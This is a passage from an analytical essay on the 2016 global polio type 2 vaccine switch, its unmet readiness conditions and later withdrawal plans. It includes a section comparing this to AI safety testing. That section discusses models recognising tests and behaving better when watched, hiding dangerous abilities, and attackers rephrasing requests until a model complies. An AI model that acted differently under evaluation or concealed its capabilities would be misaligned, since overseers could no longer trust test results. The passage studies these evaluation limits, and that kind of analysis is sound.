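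Laboratories work out the dates from the virus's mutations. Poliovirus makes copying errors as it spreads, and many of them persist. Laboratories read a stretch of about 900 genetic letters that codes for one of the proteins in the virus's shell, and count the differences from the vaccine strain. *Update on Vaccine-Derived Poliovirus Outbreaks* (Mbaeyi, Alleman and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual rate as about ten changes a year in this stretch. Specialists classify a type 2 virus as vaccine-derived once it has at least six differences.

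At ten changes a year, the Somali virus would have been spreading for nearly four years when laboratories found it, and the Philippine virus for more than six. Molodecky and Sutter's dates imply about three and five years, so the rule is only rough. Even good data can leave a wide range of possible dates. *Estimating the Extent of Vaccine-Derived Poliovirus Infection* describes an older type 2 lineage with 28 dated samples. Researchers fitted a line to the rising number of mutations and traced the lineage back to about 1983, with a plausible range of July 1979 to March 1986.

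This uncertainty does not change the conclusion for the two oldest lineages in the table. If the Somali lineage had begun after the switch, it would have had to accumulate its 38 changes in about 18 months, at roughly 25 a year. The Philippine lineage would have had to accumulate about 20 a year, twice the usual rate, for three years. The dates for Nigeria and Pakistan are less certain because a few more or fewer chance mutations make a bigger difference to a count of 10 or 12.

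Somalia shows how a lineage could go unnoticed for so long. The country was meeting its targets for paralysis surveillance, but the first patient known to have been paralysed by the virus fell ill in May 2018, seven months after laboratories first found it in sewage from the region around the capital. More than 300,000 children lived in areas that vaccinators could not reach, and Mbaeyi and colleagues think the virus had probably emerged among them.

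National averages can hide such gaps for years. Mendes, Mohamed and colleagues (2024) report in *Persistent Transmission of Circulating Vaccine-Derived Poliovirus* that Somalia as a whole met its target every year from 2021 to 2023, while Banadir, the region that includes the capital, missed it all three years. Banadir also accounted for 90% of the type 2 virus found in sewage. The lineage that laboratories discovered in 2017 was still causing paralysis in March 2024.

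Although the planners could not have known about these particular lineages, they could have identified the places they knew least about. Molodecky and Sutter note that by 2015 researchers had identified gaps in type 2 immunity in many high-risk areas, and that national estimates of immunity were too high. An accurate statement in April 2016 would have been that wild type 2 was extinct, that the programme had dealt with nearly all the vaccine-derived outbreaks it knew of, and that in some places it would probably have missed another.

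### Why silence means less for AI

Wild type 2 poliovirus died out once its chain of infected people was broken, but AI capabilities do not die out in this way. Even if a developer withdraws a model that is good at writing attack software, copies will remain on private computers if anyone could download it. The developer's next model may well be better at the same task. A test that finds no dangerous ability therefore applies only to one model on one date, with the tools and instructions the testers gave it.

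People who want to misuse a model also adapt. They can rephrase a request until the model complies and then publish the wording that worked. A year without a successful attack may mean that the model is safe, or that nobody has yet found an attack that works.

Suppose testers nevertheless run n trials and see no harmful result. If the trials are independent and each has the same chance p of a harmful result, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. This is the polio calculation in reverse. Seeing 6,000 infections without paralysis would suggest that the risk per infection is no higher than about 3/6,000, or one in 2,000.

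If an AI model completes 3,000 trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below one in 1,000. But a model with a rate just under that limit would still fail nearly 1,000 times a day if it handled a million similar requests a day.

The trials are rarely independent. Testers often write a few dozen basic requests and vary the wording of each. If 3,000 trials consist of 30 requests with 100 versions each, and the versions of a request nearly always succeed or fail together, there are in effect only about 30 trials, and the upper limit is 10% instead of 0.1%. Developers also can't learn much about attackers from a sample of ordinary requests, because attackers deliberately look for the rare request that fails. The problem in Borno was similar, since many good results from accessible districts were little evidence about the places that health workers could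 not enter.

Unlike poliovirus, an AI model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. If a model recognises 90% of the 3,000 trials as tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 300 are evidence of its normal behaviour, and the upper limit rises from one in 1,000 to one in 100. If it recognises all of them, even a million clean results would not show how it behaves in ordinary use.

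Suppose a model attacks another company's software during a hacking test. Its developer trains a new version, which attacks less often in the same test but also says more often that it is being tested. The new version may be safer, or it may only be better at recognising tests. The lower attack rate is consistent with both explanations.

A model that thinks it is being tested can also look worse than it is, because it may do things it would not do to a real target. Testers could tell the model that the target is real and see whether it still attacks, but the model may not believe them.

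The polio laboratories could check their methods because they kept finding viruses related to the one they were looking for. AI developers can run a similar check by training a model to hide a dangerous ability and seeing whether testers who have not been told about it can find it. If the testers miss it, their failure to find the same ability in other models is weak evidence that those models lack it. The evidence is better if the testers do find it, though a model that learned to hide an ability on its own might hide it differently.

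### Persuasion

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of dangers it formally tracks under its safety framework, its published policy on which dangerous capabilities call for which safeguards. The original list also included hacking, weapons of mass destruction and the ability to act autonomously. In 2024, OpenAI had rated its model GPT-4o "medium" for persuasion, on a scale from low to critical.

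OpenAI justified this by claiming that other defences were more suitable, not that its models could no longer persuade people. The revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reserves tracking for capabilities that meet several criteria, including that they could cause severe harm and that the harm would be immediate or impossible to undo. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said that it would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. A claim that other defences are more suitable needs different evidence from a claim that the threat has gone.

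In published experiments with short written debates on political and social questions, AI models have changed people's minds at least as well as human opponents have, so it is hard to argue that their ability to persuade is weak.

But people in a debate have agreed to take part in an open argument. Debate experiments therefore do not show how far a popular chatbot could shift its users' views by slipping in occasional remarks, which might have much less effect. They also do not measure anything close to the severe harm in OpenAI's definition, so OpenAI can still argue that persuasion does not belong on the list.

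However, OpenAI's framework no longer requires a persuasion rating for each new model, so the public depends more on outside researchers to notice when models become more persuasive. The polio programme kept testing for type 2 after it had certified the wild virus extinct and withdrawn the vaccine, which is how it found the Somali lineage.

### ChatGPT and mental health

A second OpenAI decision came closer to declaring a problem solved. OpenAI had made its chatbot, ChatGPT, cautious because of concerns about users' mental health, which made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without such problems. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that the company would relax ChatGPT's restrictions. He wrote that OpenAI had "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could now safely do so in most cases.

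The announcement mentioned new tools but gave no figures. OpenAI published figures later that month in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It estimated that in a given week, 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages correspond to roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

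There were therefore still many vulnerable users, but OpenAI claimed that ChatGPT now responded to them better. The company had worked with more than 170 mental health experts to change the model, making answers that fell short of the company's standards 65% to 80% less common, depending on the type of problem. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated model met the standards 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version.

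That is a real improvement, but it is weak evidence that the serious problems had been dealt with. OpenAI chose unusually hard conversations for the test, so the failure rate among all 1.2 million people is probably lower than 9%, a rate that would be alarming at that scale. For the same reason, nobody can use the result to work out how many users receive a harmful answer. OpenAI also set the standards and ran the test, and it had a commercial interest in a chatbot that people enjoyed more.

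The figures also described only the model that OpenAI was using in October. In November it released GPT-5.1, which had a warmer default tone and gave users more ways to adjust it. A friendlier chatbot might comfort lonely users or make them more dependent on it, and the October results could not settle this because they came from a different model. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI did add mental health and emotional reliance to the standard safety tests it publishes with new models. Altman had also said that verified adults would be able to use ChatGPT for erotica from December, but OpenAI missed that date.

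Users and their families have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users. The lawsuits do not show that relaxing the restrictions caused harm, because a complaint can concern conversations from before the change and offers no comparison with what would have happened if the restrictions had stayed in place. A useful comparison would need the rate of harmful answers in real conversations, measured the same way before and after the change.

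## The conditions set for the switch, and the decision to proceed with some unmet

The planners of the polio switch knew they might be wrong about how much type 2 virus was left, so they decided in advance what had to be in place before countries gave up the vaccine. SAGE recommended five readiness criteria, and the World Health Assembly adopted them in May 2014, according to WHO (2014). The SAGE Polio Working Group (2015), a smaller panel that prepared SAGE's decisions on polio, lists them in a report from September 2015:

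1. Countries introduce at least one dose of inactivated vaccine into their routine schedules.
2. They have access to a bivalent oral vaccine licensed for routine use.
3. Health authorities put surveillance and response protocols for type 2 virus into effect and build up a stockpile of mOPV2.
4. Laboratories and vaccine makers complete the first phase of containment, in which they list the poliovirus they hold and destroy or secure the type 2 material.
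5. The certification commission verifies that wild type 2 virus is extinct.

Before a definite date could be set, the world also had to go at least six months without a persistent outbreak of vaccine-derived type 2 poliovirus. An outbreak is persistent if the virus is still spreading more than six months after laboratories detect it.

Persistence is measured from the date of detection, so an undetected lineage can spread for years without counting as persistent. Poor surveillance therefore made this condition easier to meet. In Guinea, type 2 virus paralysed a child in August 2014, but the Ebola epidemic kept the country from sending stool samples abroad for testing. The programme confirmed the outbreak only in September 2015, when it found a related virus in a patient in Mali. The outbreak did not count as persistent under the definition, although the virus had been around for at least a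 year.

### Conditions without numbers

GPEI's strategic plan for 2013 to 2018 contained three kinds of condition for the switch: a trigger would start it, a prerequisite had to be in place first, and a target was a level to aim for that could be missed without stopping it. The plan called for routine vaccination coverage to rise by 10% a year in the ten countries at highest risk, a target that was unrealistic according to Molodecky and Sutter. The dose of inactivated vaccine was supposed to be a prerequisite, but the planners did not say what would happen if manufacturers could not supply it. Without such a rule, planners can easily start treating a prerequisite as a target once the date is near.

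Some conditions also lacked a measurable standard. Planners wanted type 2 immunity to be "high" everywhere but set no minimum. They wanted enough surveillance capacity to detect vaccine-derived outbreaks, a phrase that does not tell a health ministry how many outbreaks it may miss. Where the plan gave no standard, Molodecky and Sutter proposed one and asked a board of polio experts to approve it. They did this in 2023 and 2024, when everyone involved knew how the switch had turned out. Their verdicts on the main conditions are these:

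| Condition | Standard | Met? | Did the gap matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wild type 2 eradicated | Resolution of the certification commission | Yes, September 2015 | No gap |
| Bivalent vaccine licensed | Approval for routine use in all countries | Yes | No gap |
| Persistent outbreaks ended | None before the switch | No: virus in Borno, Nigeria, reported on 28 April 2016 | Yes: the mOPV2 used against it seeded new outbreaks |
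| Inactivated vaccine everywhere | At least one dose in every country using the oral vaccine | No: about half the supply, 49 countries without | Yes: lower immunity, and almost none to spare for outbreaks |
| Stockpile of mOPV2 | 750 million doses | No: 519 million | Yes: it ran down quickly |
| Surveillance | More than two non-polio paralysis reports per 100,000 children, adequate stool samples from over 80%, and over 90% of outbreaks found before the virus has changed by 1% | No: seven silent lineages | Yes: they seeded outbreaks among children with falling immunity |
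| Containment | Inventories complete in all countries | No: large amounts of type 2 vaccine still in storage | Probably little: one outbreak definitely came from leftover vaccine |

Molodecky and Sutter assess ten triggers and prerequisites and find six of them unmet. Reviewers writing soon after the switch had concluded that the programme had largely met its conditions. The assessments differ partly because the conditions lacked clear standards. SAGE's third criterion required a stockpile but set no size, so 519 million doses satisfied it, although this was well short of the 750 million in an earlier procurement plan.

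The surveillance standard suggests what a better condition might have been. Its first two parts measure how hard health workers look for the virus, and Somalia had scored well on measures of that kind while the virus went undetected. The third part measures results. A change of 1% is about nine genetic letters, or roughly a year of spread. Molodecky and Sutter give dates for six of the silent lineages, and laboratories found each one only after it had at least ten changes, so surveillance failed this test all six times. Planners could not have counted lineages they had not yet found, but they could have checked how old recent outbreaks were when they were detected.

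### A looser test for persistent outbreaks

The trigger was the most exact of the conditions, and SAGE loosened it a year before the switch. According to Ramirez Gonzalez and colleagues, the original plan was for SAGE to decide in October 2015. If laboratories had found no persistent type 2 virus in the six months before September, the switch would go ahead in April 2016. Any detection in that period would postpone it until at least April 2017.

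According to WHO (2015), only Nigeria and Pakistan had persistent outbreaks, and SAGE had asked both in October 2014 to stop them by the middle of 2015. GPEI's *Oral Polio Vaccine Switch On Track for April 2016* (2015) reported that by SAGE's April 2015 meeting, Nigeria had had no persistent cases since November and Pakistan had had none since December. SAGE told countries to treat April 2016 as a firm date for the switch and said it would consider a delay only if its working group reported in October that the risk of persistent transmission was high.

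The new test depended on how experts judged a risk instead of whether a laboratory found the virus. The working group's later figures show that both countries still had persistent virus in March 2015. Nigeria then had a case on 16 May, which PAHO lists as the last from a persistent outbreak. That strain had been spreading for about nine months since laboratories first found it in sewage in August 2014. Under the original rule, this case alone would have postponed the switch by a year. SAGE confirmed the date on 20 October, less than six months after the case.

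The working group judged that the strain had probably died out, and it was right. Molodecky and Sutter count this outbreak among those that trivalent campaigns ended before the switch. A strict rule would have delayed the whole switch because of an outbreak that was nearly over.

But the rule would also have kept optimism about harder-to-detect outbreaks from influencing the decision. SAGE had no agreed response to a persistent outbreak found after September 2015, according to Ramirez Gonzalez and colleagues. The report from Borno came on 28 April 2016, after many countries had made the switch. Molodecky and Sutter call this condition "largely met" in their main text, because the programme had stopped every other known outbreak, but their table lists it as not met.

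### Why the working group preferred not to wait

The working group met on 7 and 8 September 2015 and unanimously recommended going ahead. It acknowledged that countries had not fully met all the criteria but saw "no critical gaps". The commission had also not yet certified wild type 2 extinct, but the group assumed it would do so two weeks later.

Its main argument was that waiting would not make an outbreak around the time of the switch any less likely, because the live vaccine would keep starting new lineages in the meantime. This is a good argument about how often outbreaks start, but it doesn't address how far they spread. That depends on how many children are immune, how much vaccine is in stock and how well campaigns reach people, all of which could have changed with another year.

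The group expected conditions for the switch to get worse if it was delayed. Because of the campaign against wild virus, GPEI had more staff and better surveillance in Africa than ever before, but it could not maintain them at that level indefinitely. Nigeria and Pakistan were relatively calm, but conflict might make vaccination there harder again. The group also estimated that during a year's delay the type 2 vaccine would directly paralyse another 100 to 200 children, and new outbreaks would paralyse a smaller number.

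Another argument against postponing was that countries had already put money and political effort into preparing for April 2016. The group warned that if SAGE postponed the switch, countries might take the next date less seriously and be less ready for it, and GPEI might lose credibility with its donors. That concern was realistic, but it applies to any postponement, however good the reason. It also grows as preparations advance, so it is strongest when planners find out whether their conditions hold.

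The group based its confidence in stopping outbreaks on a record that overstated the programme's success. Outside Nigeria and Pakistan, the programme had stopped 11 of 12 vaccine-derived type 2 outbreaks between 2010 and 2015 within six months. Adding only the two recent outbreaks in those countries that became persistent lowers the success rate from 92% to 79%. The programme had also achieved these results while most children still routinely received type 2 oral vaccine, which would end in April 2016.

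The only risk the working group linked specifically to switching in 2016 was that virus might escape from a laboratory or factory. Containment was behind schedule, and only 15 of 47 African countries had finished listing the facilities that held wild poliovirus. The group thought countries could reduce the danger substantially by destroying wild type 2 by the end of 2015 and other unneeded type 2 material by July 2016. WHO's *Evidence to Recommendation Table*, a form that sets out the group's reasoning for SAGE, describes this risk as difficult to quantify and gives no other evidence of harm from the switch. It also estimates that keeping to the date would save $170 million, which the group considered too little to affect the decision much.

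Of the unmet conditions, containment seems to have mattered least. Molodecky and Sutter say in their evaluation that leftover trivalent vaccine probably started several outbreaks, but they can trace only one to it with certainty.

Delaying the switch by a year would have led to roughly 150 to 250 cases of paralysis in all, if new outbreaks that year had paralysed about 50 children, the yearly average before the switch. Outbreaks after the switch paralysed more than 3,300 children in eight years, so the delay would have been worthwhile if it had prevented at least 5% to 8% of those cases.

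That is a low standard, but a one-year delay might not have met it. The shortage of inactivated vaccine lasted longer than that, and GPEI's capacity might have shrunk, as the working group feared. The case is stronger for a delay in which SAGE used the time to fix specific problems, above all low immunity where outbreaks were most likely, and set no new date until countries had fixed them.

### Too little inactivated vaccine

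Molodecky and Sutter report that GPEI had secured 233 million doses of inactivated vaccine by the time of the switch and was 208 million short.

The working group had expected 115 of the 126 countries that needed to introduce the vaccine to do so in time. Instead, 20 introduced it late, and others began using it and then ran out. Molodecky and Sutter give the number that ran out as 16 in their text and 29 in their table. The total of 49 countries without vaccine uses the higher figure.

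GPEI reasonably rationed the scarce injected vaccine by giving priority to countries with a history of vaccine-derived type 2 outbreaks or with wild virus still spreading. *A World Free of Polio* (Patel and Orenstein, 2016), published two months before the switch, argued that delays of a few months in low-risk countries were unlikely to raise the short-term risk of outbreaks. This was right about the short term. But Angola and Ghana, which had to wait because they had never had a vaccine-derived type 2 outbreak, did not introduce the injected vaccine until January 2018, and their low risk had depended partly on the oral vaccine they stopped using at the switch. Outbreaks began in both countries in 2019 and paralysed 141 children in Angola and 33 in Ghana.

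Even a full supply would have left many children without the vaccine, because the criterion required countries only to introduce it, not to reach a particular share of children. Nigeria introduced it in February 2015 and the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) in April 2015, so both met the criterion a year early. But in 2016, only 52% of children in Nigeria and 54% in the DRC received a first dose. The failure to stop early outbreaks did the most harm in these two countries.

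The shortage probably increased the number of paralysed children more than the number of outbreaks, since the injection does little to stop the virus from spreading. Molodecky and Sutter therefore list it as a contributing factor, not the main reason for the failure. They also cite an estimate that the doses countries did receive protected more than 50,000 children.

Health workers could have stretched the supply by injecting a smaller dose into the skin. In September 2015, the working group welcomed a promising trial of this method among adults in Cuba, and SAGE recommended the method in 2017. Few countries adopted it, partly because the injection takes skill and the devices that make it easier are expensive.

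### Gaps in immunity that planners knew about

Researchers had found the gaps in type 2 immunity by studying the vaccination histories of children paralysed for reasons other than polio. Molodecky and Sutter reproduce maps by Pons-Salort and colleagues that show immunity in such countries in the first half of 2015. The maps appeared in a journal only in October 2016, but Molodecky co-wrote the paper, and her work on immunity had already informed GPEI's decisions. GPEI used estimates of this kind to work out how many trivalent campaigns each country needed. It had set no minimum level of immunity, so no estimate could show that a country was unready.

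The working group was satisfied with Nigeria's campaigns but thought Pakistan had scheduled too little trivalent vaccine, and it strongly recommended a review of Pakistan's plans. Pakistan had a difficult choice because it was still fighting wild type 1 virus, against which the bivalent vaccine works better. In the year before the switch, Pakistan used about 71 million trivalent doses in campaigns, while Nigeria, which has a similar population, used 296 million. One of the silent lineages began in Pakistan during that year.

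Earlier in 2015, Kalkowska and colleagues, including the modellers Duintjer Tebbens and Thompson, had asked for certainty that persistent outbreaks had stopped. SAGE accepted a lower standard and went ahead on the judgement that they had probably stopped. Patel and Orenstein supported the switch but called the risk of outbreaks "low but real" and warned that inactivated vaccine might not prevent new ones from emerging.

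SAGE approved the switch with cautions. According to GPEI, it wanted the outbreaks in Guinea and South Sudan fully stopped, and GPEI's *PolioPipeline 11* (2016) also lists Nigeria among the outbreaks that still had to end. The working group planned to review progress in January 2016, but SAGE had already told countries to treat the date as definitive. The warnings led to more campaigns and closer monitoring, but none set a point at which the switch would be stopped.

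### What the firm date achieved, and what it cost

Without a firm date, many countries would probably not have been ready. GPEI first assumed that governments could prepare in the six months after SAGE's final decision, but immunization staff said they needed at least a year to license the new vaccine, count their stocks, find money and train health workers. Ramirez Gonzalez and colleagues write that many people doubted a worldwide switch was feasible, and that the conditional date was hard to explain. After SAGE made the date firm, preparation sped up. By September 2015, 118 of the 155 countries and territories had a national plan with a budget, and by the end of the year 147 had one.

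Vaccine makers also needed notice. *Considerations for the Full Global Withdrawal of Oral Polio Vaccine* (Hampton, Maufras du Châtellier and colleagues, 2017) puts the time needed to produce oral vaccine at up to 24 months. Companies were winding down production of the trivalent vaccine before April 2016, so a late postponement could have left countries short of the vaccine they still needed.

The objection to a firm date is that it encourages people to satisfy the wording of a condition and neglect its purpose. Molodecky and Sutter give the Democratic Republic of the Congo as an example. After almost a year without a campaign that used type 2 vaccine, the country held two national trivalent campaigns back to back in March and April 2016. Such campaigns were meant to raise immunity before the switch, and they do this best when spread over the year, because later rounds reach children missed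 earlier and can stop any lineage that earlier rounds started. The two rounds in the final weeks released a great deal of live virus among children with low immunity, just before the country gave up the vaccine that could have stopped its spread. Molodecky and Sutter blame the rush for lineages that laboratories detected about a year later, and more than 700 children in the country have been paralysed since the switch.

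The dates support only part of this account. Molodecky and Sutter themselves estimate that the lineage laboratories found in February 2017 was already about four months old when the campaigns began. The campaigns therefore did not start that lineage, though they failed to stop it and may have started others. The long gap before the campaigns may have done as much damage as the haste at the end. The switch date had become more important than the level of immunity, since nobody postponed the switch in a country that had just gone most of a year without a campaign.

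A firm date need not have this effect if planners also decide in advance what will happen if a condition fails. The original rule on persistent outbreaks did this by setting a test, a period and a one-year penalty. SAGE had no such rule for the supply of inactivated vaccine or for immunity, so it had to judge each shortfall after countries had begun to prepare. For the eventual withdrawal of the bivalent vaccine, Molodecky and Sutter recommend that planners define each prerequisite clearly, state what they will do if it is unmet, and commission an alternative plan from critics. Even then, manufacturers will want two years' notice, and nobody can know that far ahead whether an outbreak will be spreading on the chosen day.

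## Withdrawing everywhere at once, in stages, or not yet

The date of the switch was hard to move partly because all countries had to share it. Once a country stops using live type 2 vaccine, travellers from a neighbour that still uses it can carry the virus to children who have never had that vaccine. Specialists argued as early as 2005 that all countries should stop within a few weeks of each other (quoted in Farrell, Hampton and colleagues, 2017, *Monitoring and Validation of the Global Replacement of tOPV with bOPV*).

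### How far apart could countries have switched?

Duintjer Tebbens, Hampton and Thompson (2016), in *Implementation of coordinated global serotype 2 oral poliovirus vaccine cessation*, tried to work out how much delay between countries would be dangerous. They used a computer model that divides the world into 710 populations of about ten million people, and looked at the 520 that had relied entirely on oral vaccine in 2013. For each one they calculated how many people an infected person would infect on average:

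R = R₀ × (1 − m)

R₀ is the value of R when nobody is immune, and m is the share of the population that is effectively immune to catching the virus and passing it on. If R₀ is 10 and m is 90%, R is exactly 1. An imported virus dies out if R is below 1 and can establish itself if R is above 1.

The model divides the vaccine virus's mutation into 20 stages, from the virus in the vial to one that spreads as easily as wild virus. The modellers assumed that every country had introduced inactivated vaccine and that countries with weak routine vaccination had run extra trivalent campaigns before the switch. They then repeated the calculation without those campaigns. The table shows how long after the switch the first of the 520 populations became vulnerable.

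| Imported type 2 virus | With extra campaigns | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged vaccine virus | At least 1.5 years | At least 1 year |
| Virus about halfway back to full strength | More than 6 months | Less than 100 days |
| Virus back at full strength | About 50 days | At once |

A neighbour that is still vaccinating and has no outbreak exports mostly virus of the first two sorts, so the two areas can switch about half a year apart. If it has an outbreak, it exports virus at full strength, and even a two-month gap is too long. In one simulation, half of an area resembling northern India switched about 270 days early, and the other half never had enough dangerous virus to export. In an area resembling northern Pakistan and Afghanistan, the half that switched late endangered the half that switched early, but it was also heading for an outbreak itself.

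By this calculation, a two-week window was much stricter than necessary, provided the campaigns had gone well. It still had practical advantages. Manufacturers were ending production of trivalent vaccine, and without a shared deadline, countries waiting for inactivated vaccine might have kept using the old drops until their stocks ran out on different dates.

But the campaigns had not gone well everywhere. The Democratic Republic of the Congo had gone almost a year without one, and type 2 lineages were already spreading unnoticed in at least six countries. The modellers had also left out the live type 2 vaccine that countries would use against outbreaks after the switch. Once these outbreak campaigns began, some countries were again giving children live type 2 virus while immunity was falling in neighbouring countries, which the common date was supposed to prevent.

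### Vials left in refrigerators

A forgotten box of trivalent vaccine could have the same effect as a neighbouring country that switched late. In a companion paper, Duintjer Tebbens, Hampton and Thompson (2016) modelled what would happen if health workers used leftover vaccine by mistake.

The danger depends on how many children get the old vaccine and how long after the switch they get it. Suppose a vaccination campaign uses it by mistake in a poorly vaccinated area like northern Pakistan and Afghanistan. If 0.1% of children under five receive it (about 1,100 in a population of ten million), an outbreak can follow only if the campaign is at least 11 months after the switch. If 15% receive it, about six months is enough. Giving it to more children than that makes an outbreak less likely, because the vaccine also immunises them. In a hypothetical population with a very infectious virus, giving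 the old vaccine to 15% of children could start an outbreak 173 days after the switch, but giving it to 99% could do so only after 651 days.

Mistakes in routine vaccination take longer to cause an outbreak. In the same poorly vaccinated area, clinics would have to use the old vaccine for half of their oral doses for about nine months, or for 0.5% of them for about 20 months, before one began. The model assumes that people mix evenly within each population and leaves out chance, so it cannot rule out an outbreak from a single dose. It does show that a leftover vial becomes more dangerous over time because the children around it lose their protection.

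The planners asked each country to inspect all its vaccine stores and at least 10% of its health facilities within two weeks of switching, starting with the facilities most likely to have old vaccine. If inspectors found old vaccine in a district, they were to visit another 5% of its facilities, and if they found more, all of its facilities. Farrell and colleagues report that inspectors reached 99% of national stores, 72% of district stores and 24% of health facilities (143,050 of 595,401).

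Inspectors found trivalent vaccine in health facilities in 58 countries. In those countries, an average of 8% of the inspected facilities still had some, and in one country 90% did. They removed what they found, but they never visited about 452,000 facilities. If 1% of those had a vial left, that would be about 4,500 facilities. The true share may have been lower, since inspectors went to the riskiest facilities first, but this assumes local staff correctly guessed which ones those were.

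Farrell and colleagues judged the monitoring efficient and effective. It far exceeded its target of 10%, and visiting every clinic within two weeks would have been impractical in large countries. Molodecky and Sutter are less satisfied, because most countries checked fewer than 30% of their health facilities and vaccine in private clinics was especially hard to collect. For the next withdrawal, they want inspectors to visit most facilities, if not all.

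Their main reason is Pakistan's 2019 outbreak. Since the switch, nearly every new type 2 lineage has emerged while health workers were using live type 2 vaccine against an outbreak in the same province, elsewhere in the country or across a border. The lineage behind that outbreak was an exception, so its most likely source is old trivalent vaccine. The outbreak lasted two years and spread through Pakistan and Afghanistan, where 15 separate lineages emerged and paralysed more than 500 children.

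Molodecky and Sutter say that leftover vaccine may have started this outbreak. They trace one outbreak to leftover vaccine with certainty but do not name it. They doubt that leftover vaccine contributed much to the switch's failure, yet the 500 cases are about 15% of all type 2 outbreak cases since 2016. Leftover vials probably did not directly cause all 500, because some of the 15 lineages likely came from the vaccine used to fight the first one. But if leftover vials started the chain, they did more damage than the evaluation suggests.

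### Should low-risk regions go first?

The programme will eventually have to withdraw the bivalent vaccine too, because its type 1 and type 3 viruses can also mutate and paralyse. Molodecky and Sutter suggest withdrawing it region by region, starting with Europe, the Americas and the Western Pacific, then South-East Asia, and finally the Eastern Mediterranean and Africa. This order would let the programme gain experience where a mistake is least likely to be serious.

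Their case counts give some support to this order. Type 2 outbreaks have paralysed more than 3,300 children since the switch, and only 54 of them lived in the three regions that would go first. But 36 of those 54 were in Tajikistan, which WHO counts as part of Europe, and 13 were in the Philippines, in the Western Pacific. Regions are therefore a crude way to group countries. Sorting individual countries by risk would keep Tajikistan out of the first group.

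GPEI's *Sustaining a Polio-free World* (2026), a draft strategy for the period after eradication, rejects the proposal and plans for all countries to stop together. It refers to modelling and to outbreaks in countries not using type 2 vaccine, but the only work it cites on this point is the 2016 study that modelled countries switching at different times. That study does warn against gaps of more than six months, and a regional withdrawal would probably involve gaps of years.

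The same model also contains an argument for the other side. Where poliovirus spreads less easily, usually because sanitation is good, Duintjer Tebbens and colleagues found that immunity typically stayed high enough to stop unchanged vaccine virus from spreading for many years, and for more than 20 years in 44 of the 520 populations. Populations in such places would still be exposed to virus that had regained its strength, but many rich countries have lived with that risk since they gave up the oral vaccine. Since the switch, type 2 virus has turned up in sewage in Britain, Canada and the United States, and it has paralysed one person across the three countries.

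The stronger objection is that success in the early stages would not show that the last stage is safe. Countries in the Americas could test whether recalling the vaccine works, whether factories deliver enough inactivated vaccine and whether private clinics hand in their stocks. But in most of those countries an imported virus would soon run out of children to infect, so their experience could not show whether health workers in northern Nigeria can stop an outbreak of type 1. A smooth first stage might even make the programme too confident about the last stage.

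A staged withdrawal would keep the oral vaccine in production. GPEI expects manufacturers to wind down once a date is set for ending its use, and expects restarting to be extremely difficult. If only some countries stop, factories will keep supplying the rest, and a country that has an outbreak after stopping can start using the vaccine again. This may be the best reason to withdraw in stages, since it holds even if nobody learns anything from the countries that stop first.

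### Why type 3 is still in the vaccine

Wild type 3 virus was last found in 2012, and the certification commission declared it eradicated in October 2019. Children still receive the type 3 part of the vaccine, although by the reasoning behind the 2016 switch it should have been withdrawn after that declaration.

GPEI's *Poliovirus Type 3 (PV3) Containment after Declaration of Wild Poliovirus Type 3* (2019), a statement issued a month before the declaration, gives SAGE's reasons for leaving type 3 in the vaccine. SAGE thought taking it out would be "an enormous programmatic and regulatory task". Countries would have had to license another vaccine for routine use and recall another old one. SAGE also feared that the work would distract the programme from wild type 1 and from the type 2 outbreaks, which were by then out of control.

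There was also much less to gain from withdrawing type 3. In Devex's *The world is now wild poliovirus type 3 free but experts warn*, a spokesman for the programme said that type 2 caused over 90% of vaccine-derived outbreaks and type 1 about 8%, which leaves very little for type 3. The type 3 strain in the vaccine does cause some of the paralysis in vaccinated children and their contacts, and will continue to do so for as long as the programme keeps it. But accepting that harm was reasonable, because certification had removed one objection to withdrawal but was not a strong reason for it, and a second switch would have competed for the staff needed to deal with the consequences of the first.

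### Plans to end all oral vaccine

The present plan is to remove types 1 and 3 together. In September 2024 SAGE approved five conditions that must all hold first, which GPEI describes as non-negotiable:

- The certification commission has certified that wild type 1 is eradicated.
- It has also certified that vaccine-derived type 2 outbreaks have ended.
- For 24 months there has been no vaccine-derived outbreak of type 1 or 3 that lasted six months or longer.
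- There are adequate stockpiles of oral vaccine against each type.
- Every country has had at least two doses of inactivated vaccine in its routine schedule for at least two years.

These conditions are stricter than those for the 2016 switch, when nobody had to certify that vaccine-derived virus was gone and one dose of inactivated vaccine was enough. If a condition isn't met, the withdrawal is postponed or cancelled. Most of the conditions for the switch had no such consequence. The programme has also adopted the principle that a delay is better than going ahead unprepared. Outbreaks like those of type 2 would be far worse with type 1, which paralyses about ten times as many of the people it infects.

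But SAGE put high immunity, sensitive surveillance and the ability to stop outbreaks on a second list, of things that would help. The withdrawal may go ahead even if countries do not fully reach those targets. All three were missing in 2016. The word "adequate" also leaves open how many doses the stockpiles should hold. The fifth condition is about schedules, which a government can change by decree, although it also calls for extra campaigns where fewer than 80% of children get the vaccine. In 2024 the first dose of inactivated vaccine reached fewer than 80% of children in 38 countries, and fewer than half in Angola and the Central African Republic.

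None of this will happen soon. GPEI calculates that if all wild type 1 and vaccine-derived type 2 transmission had stopped in 2026, certification would have been complete in 2029. WHO's *Meeting of the Strategic Advisory Group of Experts on Immunization, March 2026* (2026) reports that SAGE thinks delays are possible and has asked for contingency plans in case eradication takes longer still. The programme wants more stable oral vaccines against types 1 and 3 ready for outbreaks, but these will not go to regulators before 2030 or 2031.

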